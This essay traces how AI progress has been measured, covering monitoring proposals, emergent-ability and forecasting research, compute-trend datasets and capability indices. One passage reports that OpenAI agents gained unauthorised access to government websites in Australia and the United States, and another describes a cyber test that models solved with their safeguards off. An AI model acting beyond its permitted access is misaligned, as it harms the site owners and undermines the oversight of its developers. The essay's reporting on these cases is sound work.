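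The institute built harder tests as the old ones became too easy for the models. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company with valuable research, and took five months to design, build and secure. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that OpenAI's models had solved it the first time the institute used it, one of them in just over five hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the result does not show that AI could break into any well-protected company. The institute is a well-funded government body, but it has the same trouble as the AI Index in keeping its tests ahead of the models.

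### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark ended their paper with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Governments later adopted part of it, so the predictions can't be tested cleanly. But in July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that Britain lacked the tools to track AI effectively, and much of what governments have built since deals with the security risks of advanced models.

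They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harmed outsiders, and that governments would lack the means to respond. Outsiders have certainly suffered some harm. Fladgate describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. But the Australian case arose during training, not from a product on sale, and neither case shows that OpenAI took advantage of weak monitoring, so that part of the prediction remains unproven. The prediction about governments seems mostly right, since Narayan announced only in October 2026 that British agencies would develop ways to contain such incidents.

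Whittlestone and Clark also expected the gap between what companies and governments know to grow until surprising new products led to hurried, badly informed laws. There is good evidence that the gap is growing. The AI Security Institute warned in a letter to the Prime Minister, published on 30 November 2026 and summarised by Inc. Russia, that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments therefore risk learning about new abilities late. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into his country's health statistics website in September, three months after it happened.

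The evidence for hurried laws is weaker. Mulani and Whittlestone called policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT "hasty and panicked", but they were arguing for their own alternative, and one of them had made the prediction. In reaction to the incidents of 2026, the British government planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control over AI systems. But the bill was long overdue, and a quick amendment isn't necessarily bad.

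Monitoring did not prevent surprise either. The AI Security Institute had been testing models for three years and had access to OpenAI's latest ones, yet The Jakarta Post reports that the speed of progress surprised it. Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments that monitored AI to be surprised less often. They may still be right, since the institute noticed the acceleration within months, but its experience suggests that they overestimated how much warning measurements would give.

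Finally, they predicted that others would fill the information gap, most likely bodies that companies funded to measure AI in ways that suited the companies' commercial interests. Others did fill it, but the monitoring projects that the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed in 2023 came mainly from non-profits, a university, venture capitalists and the European Commission. Companies have had more influence by measuring themselves. The institute's letter to the Prime Minister cites Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also cites OpenAI's figure that each of its researchers oversees agents that do the equivalent of nearly six days' work every day. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledged that much of its data came from developers' internal estimates.

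## 2022 onwards: Predictable averages and sudden abilities

On 15 February 2022, six months after Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI, Anthropic published a paper for policymakers and engineers explaining why monitoring might not prevent surprises. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Deep Ganguli, Hernandez, Clark, Dario Amodei and colleagues, argued that a large model's overall performance improves predictably with scale, but that it is hard to foresee which particular abilities it will have, what people will ask of it and how it will answer. (A generative model produces text, images or other content.)

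### Steady averages and abrupt jumps

A model's loss falls predictably, following the scaling laws that Kaplan and others had fitted. Ganguli and colleagues added that models with a lower loss also tend to have better average scores across many tasks. But any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average moves slowly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

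They gave three examples of sudden improvement:

| Test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% (below 6 billion parameters) | 8% (13 billion), then 80% (175 billion) |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher) | Under 30% (below 6 billion) | 60% (280 billion) |
| Short programs (a Google model) | 6% (68 billion) | 13% (138 billion) |

Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25 percent, so the smaller Gopher models had learned almost nothing the test could detect. The Google model's success rate barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then doubled when the model's size doubled.

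Some of this abruptness comes from the spacing of the models. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so addition might have improved gradually between those sizes. Ganguli and colleagues did not know how common such jumps were. In their experience, the jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

### Abilities nobody had tested

A model can also have an ability that its developer never looked for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for their stories, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

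To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they opposed. They used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to compare the models with COMPAS, an algorithm that gives defendants a risk score. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the data and found the COMPAS scores inaccurate and racially biased.

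For each defendant, the researchers gave the model a short description covering sex, age, the charge and any criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They borrowed the wording from an earlier experiment on people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Each prompt included 50 solved examples, and the researchers took the model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". They ran the experiment both with and without the defendant's race:

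| | COMPAS | Largest model, race omitted | Largest model, race included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| False-positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants | 1.92 | 1.5 | 2.21 |

A false positive is a person whom the system expects to reoffend but who does not, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment on this measure. With race included, the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 30 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 12.6 percent of the white ones. The figures for COMPAS were 45 and 24 percent, so the model made fewer errors of this kind but distributed them less equally. (The model's two rates imply a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 2.21, so one of the published figures is probably slightly wrong.)

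Ganguli and colleagues warned that the data contain errors and biases, and that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The experiment is better evidence of hidden abilities than of sudden ones, because accuracy rose with model size towards that of COMPAS without a dramatic jump, and the ability was surprising because developers had no reason to test for it.

A clear request can still get an unexpected answer. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences that other AI systems had supposedly committed and got several details wrong. Some harms, however, grew predictably. Toxicity, meaning how rude or disrespectful an automatic detector judged the models' text to be, rose smoothly with model size.

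### Why the combination worried Anthropic

Predictability attracts investment, because if a company's product improves as the loss falls, the company can estimate both the cost of a larger model and the return on it. Ganguli and colleagues said this "de-risks" large models compared with most speculative research, where neither the cost nor the result is known.

They illustrated this by having language models predict how viewers would rate films on a scale of 1 to 5. Random guesses had an average error of 1.91, and using each film's average rating reduced it to 0.98. The largest language model reached 0.94, while the best specialised system reached 0.82. Extending the trend suggested that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, about 15,000 times as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. The exact figure is unreliable so far beyond the data, but a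 company could still conclude from it that it should not build a film recommender this way.

Companies also build large models for scientific research and prestige. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, developers in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea began announcing models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign of strong economic and prestige incentives to build such models.

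Because abilities can appear suddenly, it is hard to assess a model in advance. Tests on a small model may miss what a larger one can do, and tests on the finished model cover only what testers think to check. In 2022 developers, including Anthropic, also lacked agreed standards for safe release. They therefore had good reasons to build and release models whose effects they could not foresee.

### What Anthropic proposed

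Ganguli and colleagues recommended five kinds of intervention. They wanted governments to give academics cheap or free computing through national research clouds to study large models. Training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, compared with $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider. They also wanted developers to do more *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to publish their methods. Developers could pay outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a model.

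"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" suggested experiments in company governance, such as electing board members to represent academia or civil society. It recommended that governments turn good voluntary practices into standards and laws and, citing Whittlestone and Clark, that they fund the monitoring of AI capabilities. It also called for better tools for evaluating models, especially tools that search for unknown abilities instead of repeating a fixed test, and for a systematic study of how often abrupt jumps happen, on which tasks, and whether anything gives warning of them.

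Only this last proposal depends on forecasts of abilities. The others would be useful even if jumps in ability remained unpredictable, so they are a sensible response to the problem the paper describes.

### The catalogue of emergent abilities

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. The team, mostly from Google, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, performance stays near the level of guessing until models reach some critical scale, and then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the results of smaller models. Some of their examples were:

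| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, using written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematics word problems, using written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
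| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest of these compute figures is about 28,000 times the smallest, so the abilities did not all appear at one scale. An ability could also count as emerged while it was still unreliable. The list dates three-digit arithmetic from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which, by Ganguli's figures, got 92 percent of its additions wrong.

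The word-meaning test shows how experts could misjudge the effect of scale. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a different design at the same size. PaLM, a much larger Google model, later beat chance without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

Better methods can also produce an ability in a smaller model, so the scale at which researchers first observe it is a poor guide to the minimum it requires. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had not. Wei and colleagues thought better data and design changes might explain this. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon achieved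 similar behaviour with 11 billion.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring created the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right, so they judged that scoring didn't fully explain the jumps. The loss also didn't indicate when the score would start to rise.

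### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the main explanation for many reported jumps was scoring that gave no credit for partial success.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has a probability p of getting each token right, and its errors are independent of one another, then:

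exact matches = p^10

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose probability p of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9 goes from almost never giving a correct 10-token answer to doing so about a third of the time. Someone who counted wrong tokens would have seen the progress long before someone who counted exact matches. The same calculation applies to the scaling laws, because the per-token loss is −ln(p) and the exact-match rate is therefore e^(−10 × loss). A smoothly falling loss can thus produce a sharp rise in the score.

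Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would have about a 91 percent chance of getting none right, which would make it look completely unable to do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not independent, but their formula reproduced the shape of the published curves. They then tested the explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On the longer answers, performance jumped sharply under exact scoring but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model performed above chance.

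They could not query some of the other models for which researchers had claimed emergent abilities, so they examined published results from BIG-bench. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This fits their explanation, but how strongly it supports it depends on how many BIG-bench tasks used those rules in the first place. Chance may account for some cases too. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump. (The paper gives the total as about a million, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

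"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability by changing how networks were scored. Small networks were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly with network size. When the score instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. This proves that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it did so in every published case.

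Schaeffer and colleagues won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2023. Stanford HAI had already publicised the work under the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which was firmer than the evidence allowed. Schaeffer and colleagues write in the paper that nothing in it should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

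### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in China directly tested the scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematics word problems in each language, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

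Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, but the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. This score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues pointed out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task.

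On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75 (lower is better). Neither model's probabilities contain any information about the answer, so a smooth improvement in the score could come entirely from models becoming less overconfident. This weakens one of Schaeffer's tests, in which jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared under the Brier score, but it doesn't affect the results on arithmetic.

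Some tasks may also require a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without enough layers, regardless of the scoring method. This is a convincing counterexample to the idea that all emergence is an illusion, but the problem is artificial, and the result does not show that the same thing caused the jumps in GPT-3 or Gopher. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these describe the models' text, not their success at useful tasks.

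Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises research that attributes them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This explanation may be right, but a person who uses a model to do harm gets the same help whatever the source of its ability.

By late 2026, the evidence suggested that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches this conclusion because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs. It is still unclear which of them reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric or prompt, and whether it appears when easy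 and hard questions are analysed separately, because mixing the two can create a false threshold.

There is also a practical objection to calling the jumps a mirage. In many settings that matter for policy, success is all or nothing, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step does not gain access. For such tasks, the rise from 0.1 to 35 percent in the ten-token example is a real change in what people can do with the model. Schaeffer's analysis is still valuable because it suggests that measuring the separate steps could give warning of that change.

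### Predicting an ability before it appears

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores required smaller models that could already solve some of the problems. It is harder to predict an ability while every existing model still fails. Researchers have tried to do this using a model's loss, results from many public models, and extra training on the task.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained. A developer can therefore use a new model's loss to place it on an existing curve of scores against loss. But the relationship held for models with the same training data, design and way of dividing text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 may correspond to different scores at another company. The curve also can't show where a threshold lies until a model has crossed it.

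Overall loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more for a given ability. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens that best track performance on a task, and reports much better predictions of larger models' scores. The paper tests the method on several public model families and on partly trained versions of its authors' own models.

**From public models.** Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by using about 100 that already existed. They looked for patterns in the scores of 77 of these, from 21 families, on standard benchmarks. One general factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97 percent. Within each family, the general factor S rose steadily with the logarithm of training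 compute C:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families, since some developers get more ability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these factors to performance on a harder task. They reported that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves and could be predicted from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent.

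An outsider can use this method at little expense, even for a model whose developer keeps its training compute secret. But GPT-4 already existed when Ruan and colleagues made their prediction, so they were testing the method on withheld data, not forecasting. They recorded their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them against later models.

**From fine-tuning.** *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the threshold further. They described performance on a task with this formula, where L is the model's loss before fine-tuning:

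performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the level of guessing, and A sets how quickly performance rises once the loss drops below the threshold E. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve to the thresholds:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

Reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then gives the threshold for a model that has not been fine-tuned. Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

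Their predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. At a loss of about 2.2, an error of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 2.5 times the compute under Kaplan's law (1.048^20), which is a large part of a fourfold lead. This conversion is rough because Kaplan's law was fitted to other models, but it suggests that researchers can use the method to anticipate an ability, but not to predict exactly when it will appear.

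Work published in 2025 and 2026 has not removed the main difficulty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, task accuracy often follows simple power laws in compute when researchers control the training conditions. But later stages of training weaken that relationship, often by bringing out abilities already latent in a model. Training models on tasks like those used to test them can also make their scores look more predictable.

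### What a regulator can infer

A regulator that knows only how much compute a developer used can expect a larger model to be better on average than a smaller one of the same kind, but it cannot infer whether the model will be able to help with a cyberattack. It also should not treat the compute at which an ability first appeared as a safe limit, since later developers may reach the same ability with less.

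A score of zero on a dangerous task provides little reassurance by itself. The regulator should also ask how many questions the test contained, how many of the steps the model got right, and how the model performed after fine-tuning. In the ten-token example, a model with no exact matches might be getting 5 percent or 50 percent of its tokens right, and the second case deserves much closer attention.

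Regulators need the developer's cooperation to answer some of these questions. Fine-tuning a closed model requires special access, and for a dangerous ability it also requires examples of the behaviour that regulators want to prevent. Ruan's method needs only benchmark scores, but it works best for abilities that resemble those the benchmarks already measure.

Even a good forecast may not give governments long to respond. If training compute doubles every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, a fourfold increase takes a year. That is enough time to schedule new tests or tighten security around a model, but probably not to pass a law. These methods also all require a task that someone has already thought to test, so none would have led anyone to ask a language model which defendants would reoffend.

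## 2020–2026: How trend measurement passed to independent groups

OpenAI last updated its count of training compute in November 2019, but the newest system it included was AlphaZero, from December 2017. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 reply to OpenAI, assumes for lack of better data that growth had continued at the same pace, and asks for figures on newer projects. Researchers outside the laboratories supplied those figures over the next three years, and their series has since replaced OpenAI's in the AI Index.

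### The first outside counts

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, had published Carey's and Garfinkel's replies to OpenAI. It also collected estimates of how fast computing was getting cheaper, which Carey used for his cost limit. The work was slow and relied on old sources. For example, AI Impacts noticed that a 2001 chart by the economist William Nordhaus seemed to have a mislabelled axis, because its scale differed from other sources by a factor of about ten million.

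In February 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold (2^(31/3.4)) in the 31 months between the two models. The 1.5 is uncertain, but the other estimates are also far below 550. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero makes the ratio about two, and in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset AlphaGo Zero used more compute than GPT-3.

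For *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim and his collaborators used a larger sample of 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021, and found a doubling time of 6.2 months. Heim, an electrical engineer, spent about 300 hours on the project during a summer fellowship at Stanford. When a reader asked why the result differed from OpenAI's figure, Heim said he suspected a mixture of different selection criteria and a real slowdown, and didn't think OpenAI had misinterpreted anything. He also complained that developers rarely published how much compute they had used, and wanted disclosure to be a condition of publishing a paper.

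Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET asked what would happen if OpenAI's trend continued. In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), they priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450, using Google's advertised rates and assuming that its chips always ran at top speed. At that price GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the actual cost. If the trend had continued, a single model would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023. Even if compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date at which one model cost more than US GDP would move only from June to November 2026.

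Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. They also wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own numbers GPT-3 used 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the trend predicted about 20,000 at the time of its release. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute had doubled about every 4.8 months. Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace could not last, but compute for leading language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

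### A dataset of 123 systems

In February 2022, a month after the CSET paper, Sevilla and colleagues published the most thorough count so far. They came from five universities and GovAI. Their public spreadsheet of AI systems, started the previous year, now held 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 onwards.

To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being in use somewhere notable. Systems from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those. Unlike OpenAI, they did not require a system to have used a lot of compute for its time, but they left out a few that had used unusually little, often from new areas such as poker. Such exclusions can noticeably change the trend in a small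 sample. In Heim's earlier version, dropping one or two very efficient systems shortened the doubling time from about 7 months to 6.2.

They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods, counting only the final training run. Where they could apply both methods to the same system, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. To allow for this, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two, drew a new sample of systems from the list, fitted the trend again, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The spread of the results gave the ranges in this table:

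| Trend | Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

For all systems together since 2012, the doubling time was also 5.7 months. The large-scale group began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015 and consisted of systems that big companies trained with far more compute than usual. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these out by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice, so the grouping depends partly on how they read the chart. They said they were not confident in the category.

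They also separated the fields that OpenAI had put on one chart. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for image systems. They found no consistent trend for game-playing systems, and the range of possible slopes included a decline. OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure had depended on AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system.

### Why 5.7 months and not 3.4

Over a year, a 3.4-month doubling time gives 11.5-fold growth and a 5.7-month one gives 4.3-fold. Over five years the figures are about 205,000 and 1,500. To find out where this enormous difference came from, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017 (doubling times in months):

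| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from 2015) |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from 2015) |

For the period OpenAI studied, the new data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems, very close to what Amodei and Hernandez had found with fifteen. Their calculation holds up, and the difference between the overall estimates comes mostly from what happened afterwards.

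In the table, compute for all systems doubled every 3.7 months in the first part and every 4.5 months in the second, but more slowly than either over the whole period. This is because the trend drops where the two lines meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master used far more compute than any earlier system. They came near the end of OpenAI's period, where they pulled the line upwards. In a series that runs to 2022, they fall near the middle, and the large systems that followed make the line flatter.

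Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed or large-scale systems had split off in 2015 while ordinary ones grew as before. They preferred the second reading because the regular-scale rate hardly changed, and because OpenAI's single trend had failed to predict the years after 2017. The data cannot settle the question, since the range of doubling times for all systems was 2.8 to 6.2 months before the split and 3.3 to 7.1 after it, and even the slowdown could be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems since 2016, the line explained 93 percent of the variation without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and 66 percent with them. These two unusual projects by one company probably account for a good part of the most-quoted number in the field.

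### From a paper to an organisation

In April 2022 the group turned its side project into a research organisation, Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* names Sevilla, Heim and Tamay Besiroglu among the seven founders and says the purpose is to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, its database had grown to more than 3,700 models by November 2026.

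The institutions changed more than the people did. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues thanked Hernandez, Clark and Girish Sastry, who had led OpenAI's 2019 addendum. Sastry was still at OpenAI in 2024, when he and Heim were among the lead contacts for *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He later gave Epoch AI $100,000 for robotics research. The funder, Open Philanthropy, had also backed EFF's collection of benchmarks.

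After 2019 the AI Index moved from OpenAI's figures to those of Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for officials, reports that training compute for notable models doubles about every five months, and credits Epoch AI for a chart of where those models came from. Industry alone produced 55 notable models in 2024 and universities alone produced none, the divide OpenAI had warned about in 2019. The two organisations also worked together on *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

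Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand and that the list is not a census. The warning matters because so many people now use the same list. In 2018, anyone who doubted OpenAI's selection of fifteen systems could hope that someone else was making a different one. The AI Index and Epoch AI now share a list, so agreement between their growth rates is not independent confirmation.

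### What laboratories stopped publishing

Outside measurement depended on what developers chose to reveal. OpenAI, which had started the public count of training compute, published GPT-3's parameter and token counts, so anyone could calculate the compute used to train it. For GPT-4, then its most important model, OpenAI withheld both counts and the compute figure itself, citing competition and safety.

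Disclosure had never been good, as Heim's 2021 complaint shows. Many developers hadn't bothered to report compute, but outsiders could often work it out from a detailed paper, as Amodei and Hernandez had. They can't do this when a developer deliberately withholds those details.

Secrecy also made algorithmic efficiency harder to estimate. Without knowing how much compute a new system used, outsiders cannot tell whether it improved because of better algorithms or more compute. OpenAI's defence is partly reasonable, since rivals could use the same details to plan their own training runs. But it could have given a rounded total in FLOP without saying how it divided the compute between parameters and data.

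### Estimating a secret training run

Outsiders can still use OpenAI's chip-time method, but they have to piece together the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation from company statements, press reports, and what they know of the developer's data centres. Suppose that a developer has trained a model on chips capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and that an outsider can narrow the rest down to these ranges:

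| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Days | 80 | 95 | 110 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.1 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

In this invented case, every input is within 20 percent of its middle value, but the highest total is 2.75 times the lowest. An outsider may not know the number of chips in a real secret run even that precisely.

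Costs are even harder to estimate, as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero shows. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but the company also used it for other projects, so Carey estimated $10 million to $30 million. He also calculated that renting the chips at Google's public price would have cost about $35 million. Guessing that Google paid a tenth of that, he estimated $3 million to $10 million, including preliminary runs. He settled on $10 million, where the two ranges meet. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Epoch AI warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller, because its estimates rest on other estimates.

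Errors like these have little effect on a long trend if they are random, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Cottier and colleagues can therefore put the yearly growth in cost between 2.0- and 2.9-fold even though the cost of any one model is so uncertain. Secrecy could cause a different kind of error, because it affects the newest and largest models most. If compute really doubled every 5.7 months for four years, but outsiders underestimated the latest models by a factor of three, they would measure a doubling time of about 7 months and report a slowdown that had not happened.

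Epoch AI has responded by tracking chip sales, the capacity of large data centres and companies' spending, which are harder to hide. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Outsiders have had to go back to these cruder company-level figures because they can no longer get figures for individual models. OpenAI's 2018 objection, that a data centre runs many unrelated jobs, still applies.

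### Measuring abilities from outside

Outsiders can also measure what a finished model does, for which they don't need to know how its developer trained it. METR's *time horizon* is the best-known result of this approach. Like the British AI Security Institute, METR rates its tasks, which are mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

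P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β equal to 1, a model would succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The AI Security Institute measures horizons at 80 percent success instead of 50, so its horizons would be much shorter for the same model.

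Human working time is closer than FLOP to the horsepower-like unit that Clark wanted, because officials can easily understand it and it describes what a system can do. But it can mislead, because a model with a one-hour horizon cannot do everything a person does in an hour. The test tasks are self-contained and easy to score, unlike most real work. METR also cannot measure far beyond the longest tasks it has timed, and paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive.

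The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with another old problem, that benchmarks wear out and scores from different years don't line up. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Suppose one model took only an old test and another took only a new one. If a third model took both, its two scores show how much harder the new test is, so Epoch AI can place all three on one scale. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as in the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75.

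This partly repairs the broken time series that worried participants at the 2019 AI Index workshop. But any fault in the benchmarks, including leaked questions, also affects the index. The index also reduces a model to a single number, which Clark had warned against.

### Who pays for independent measurement

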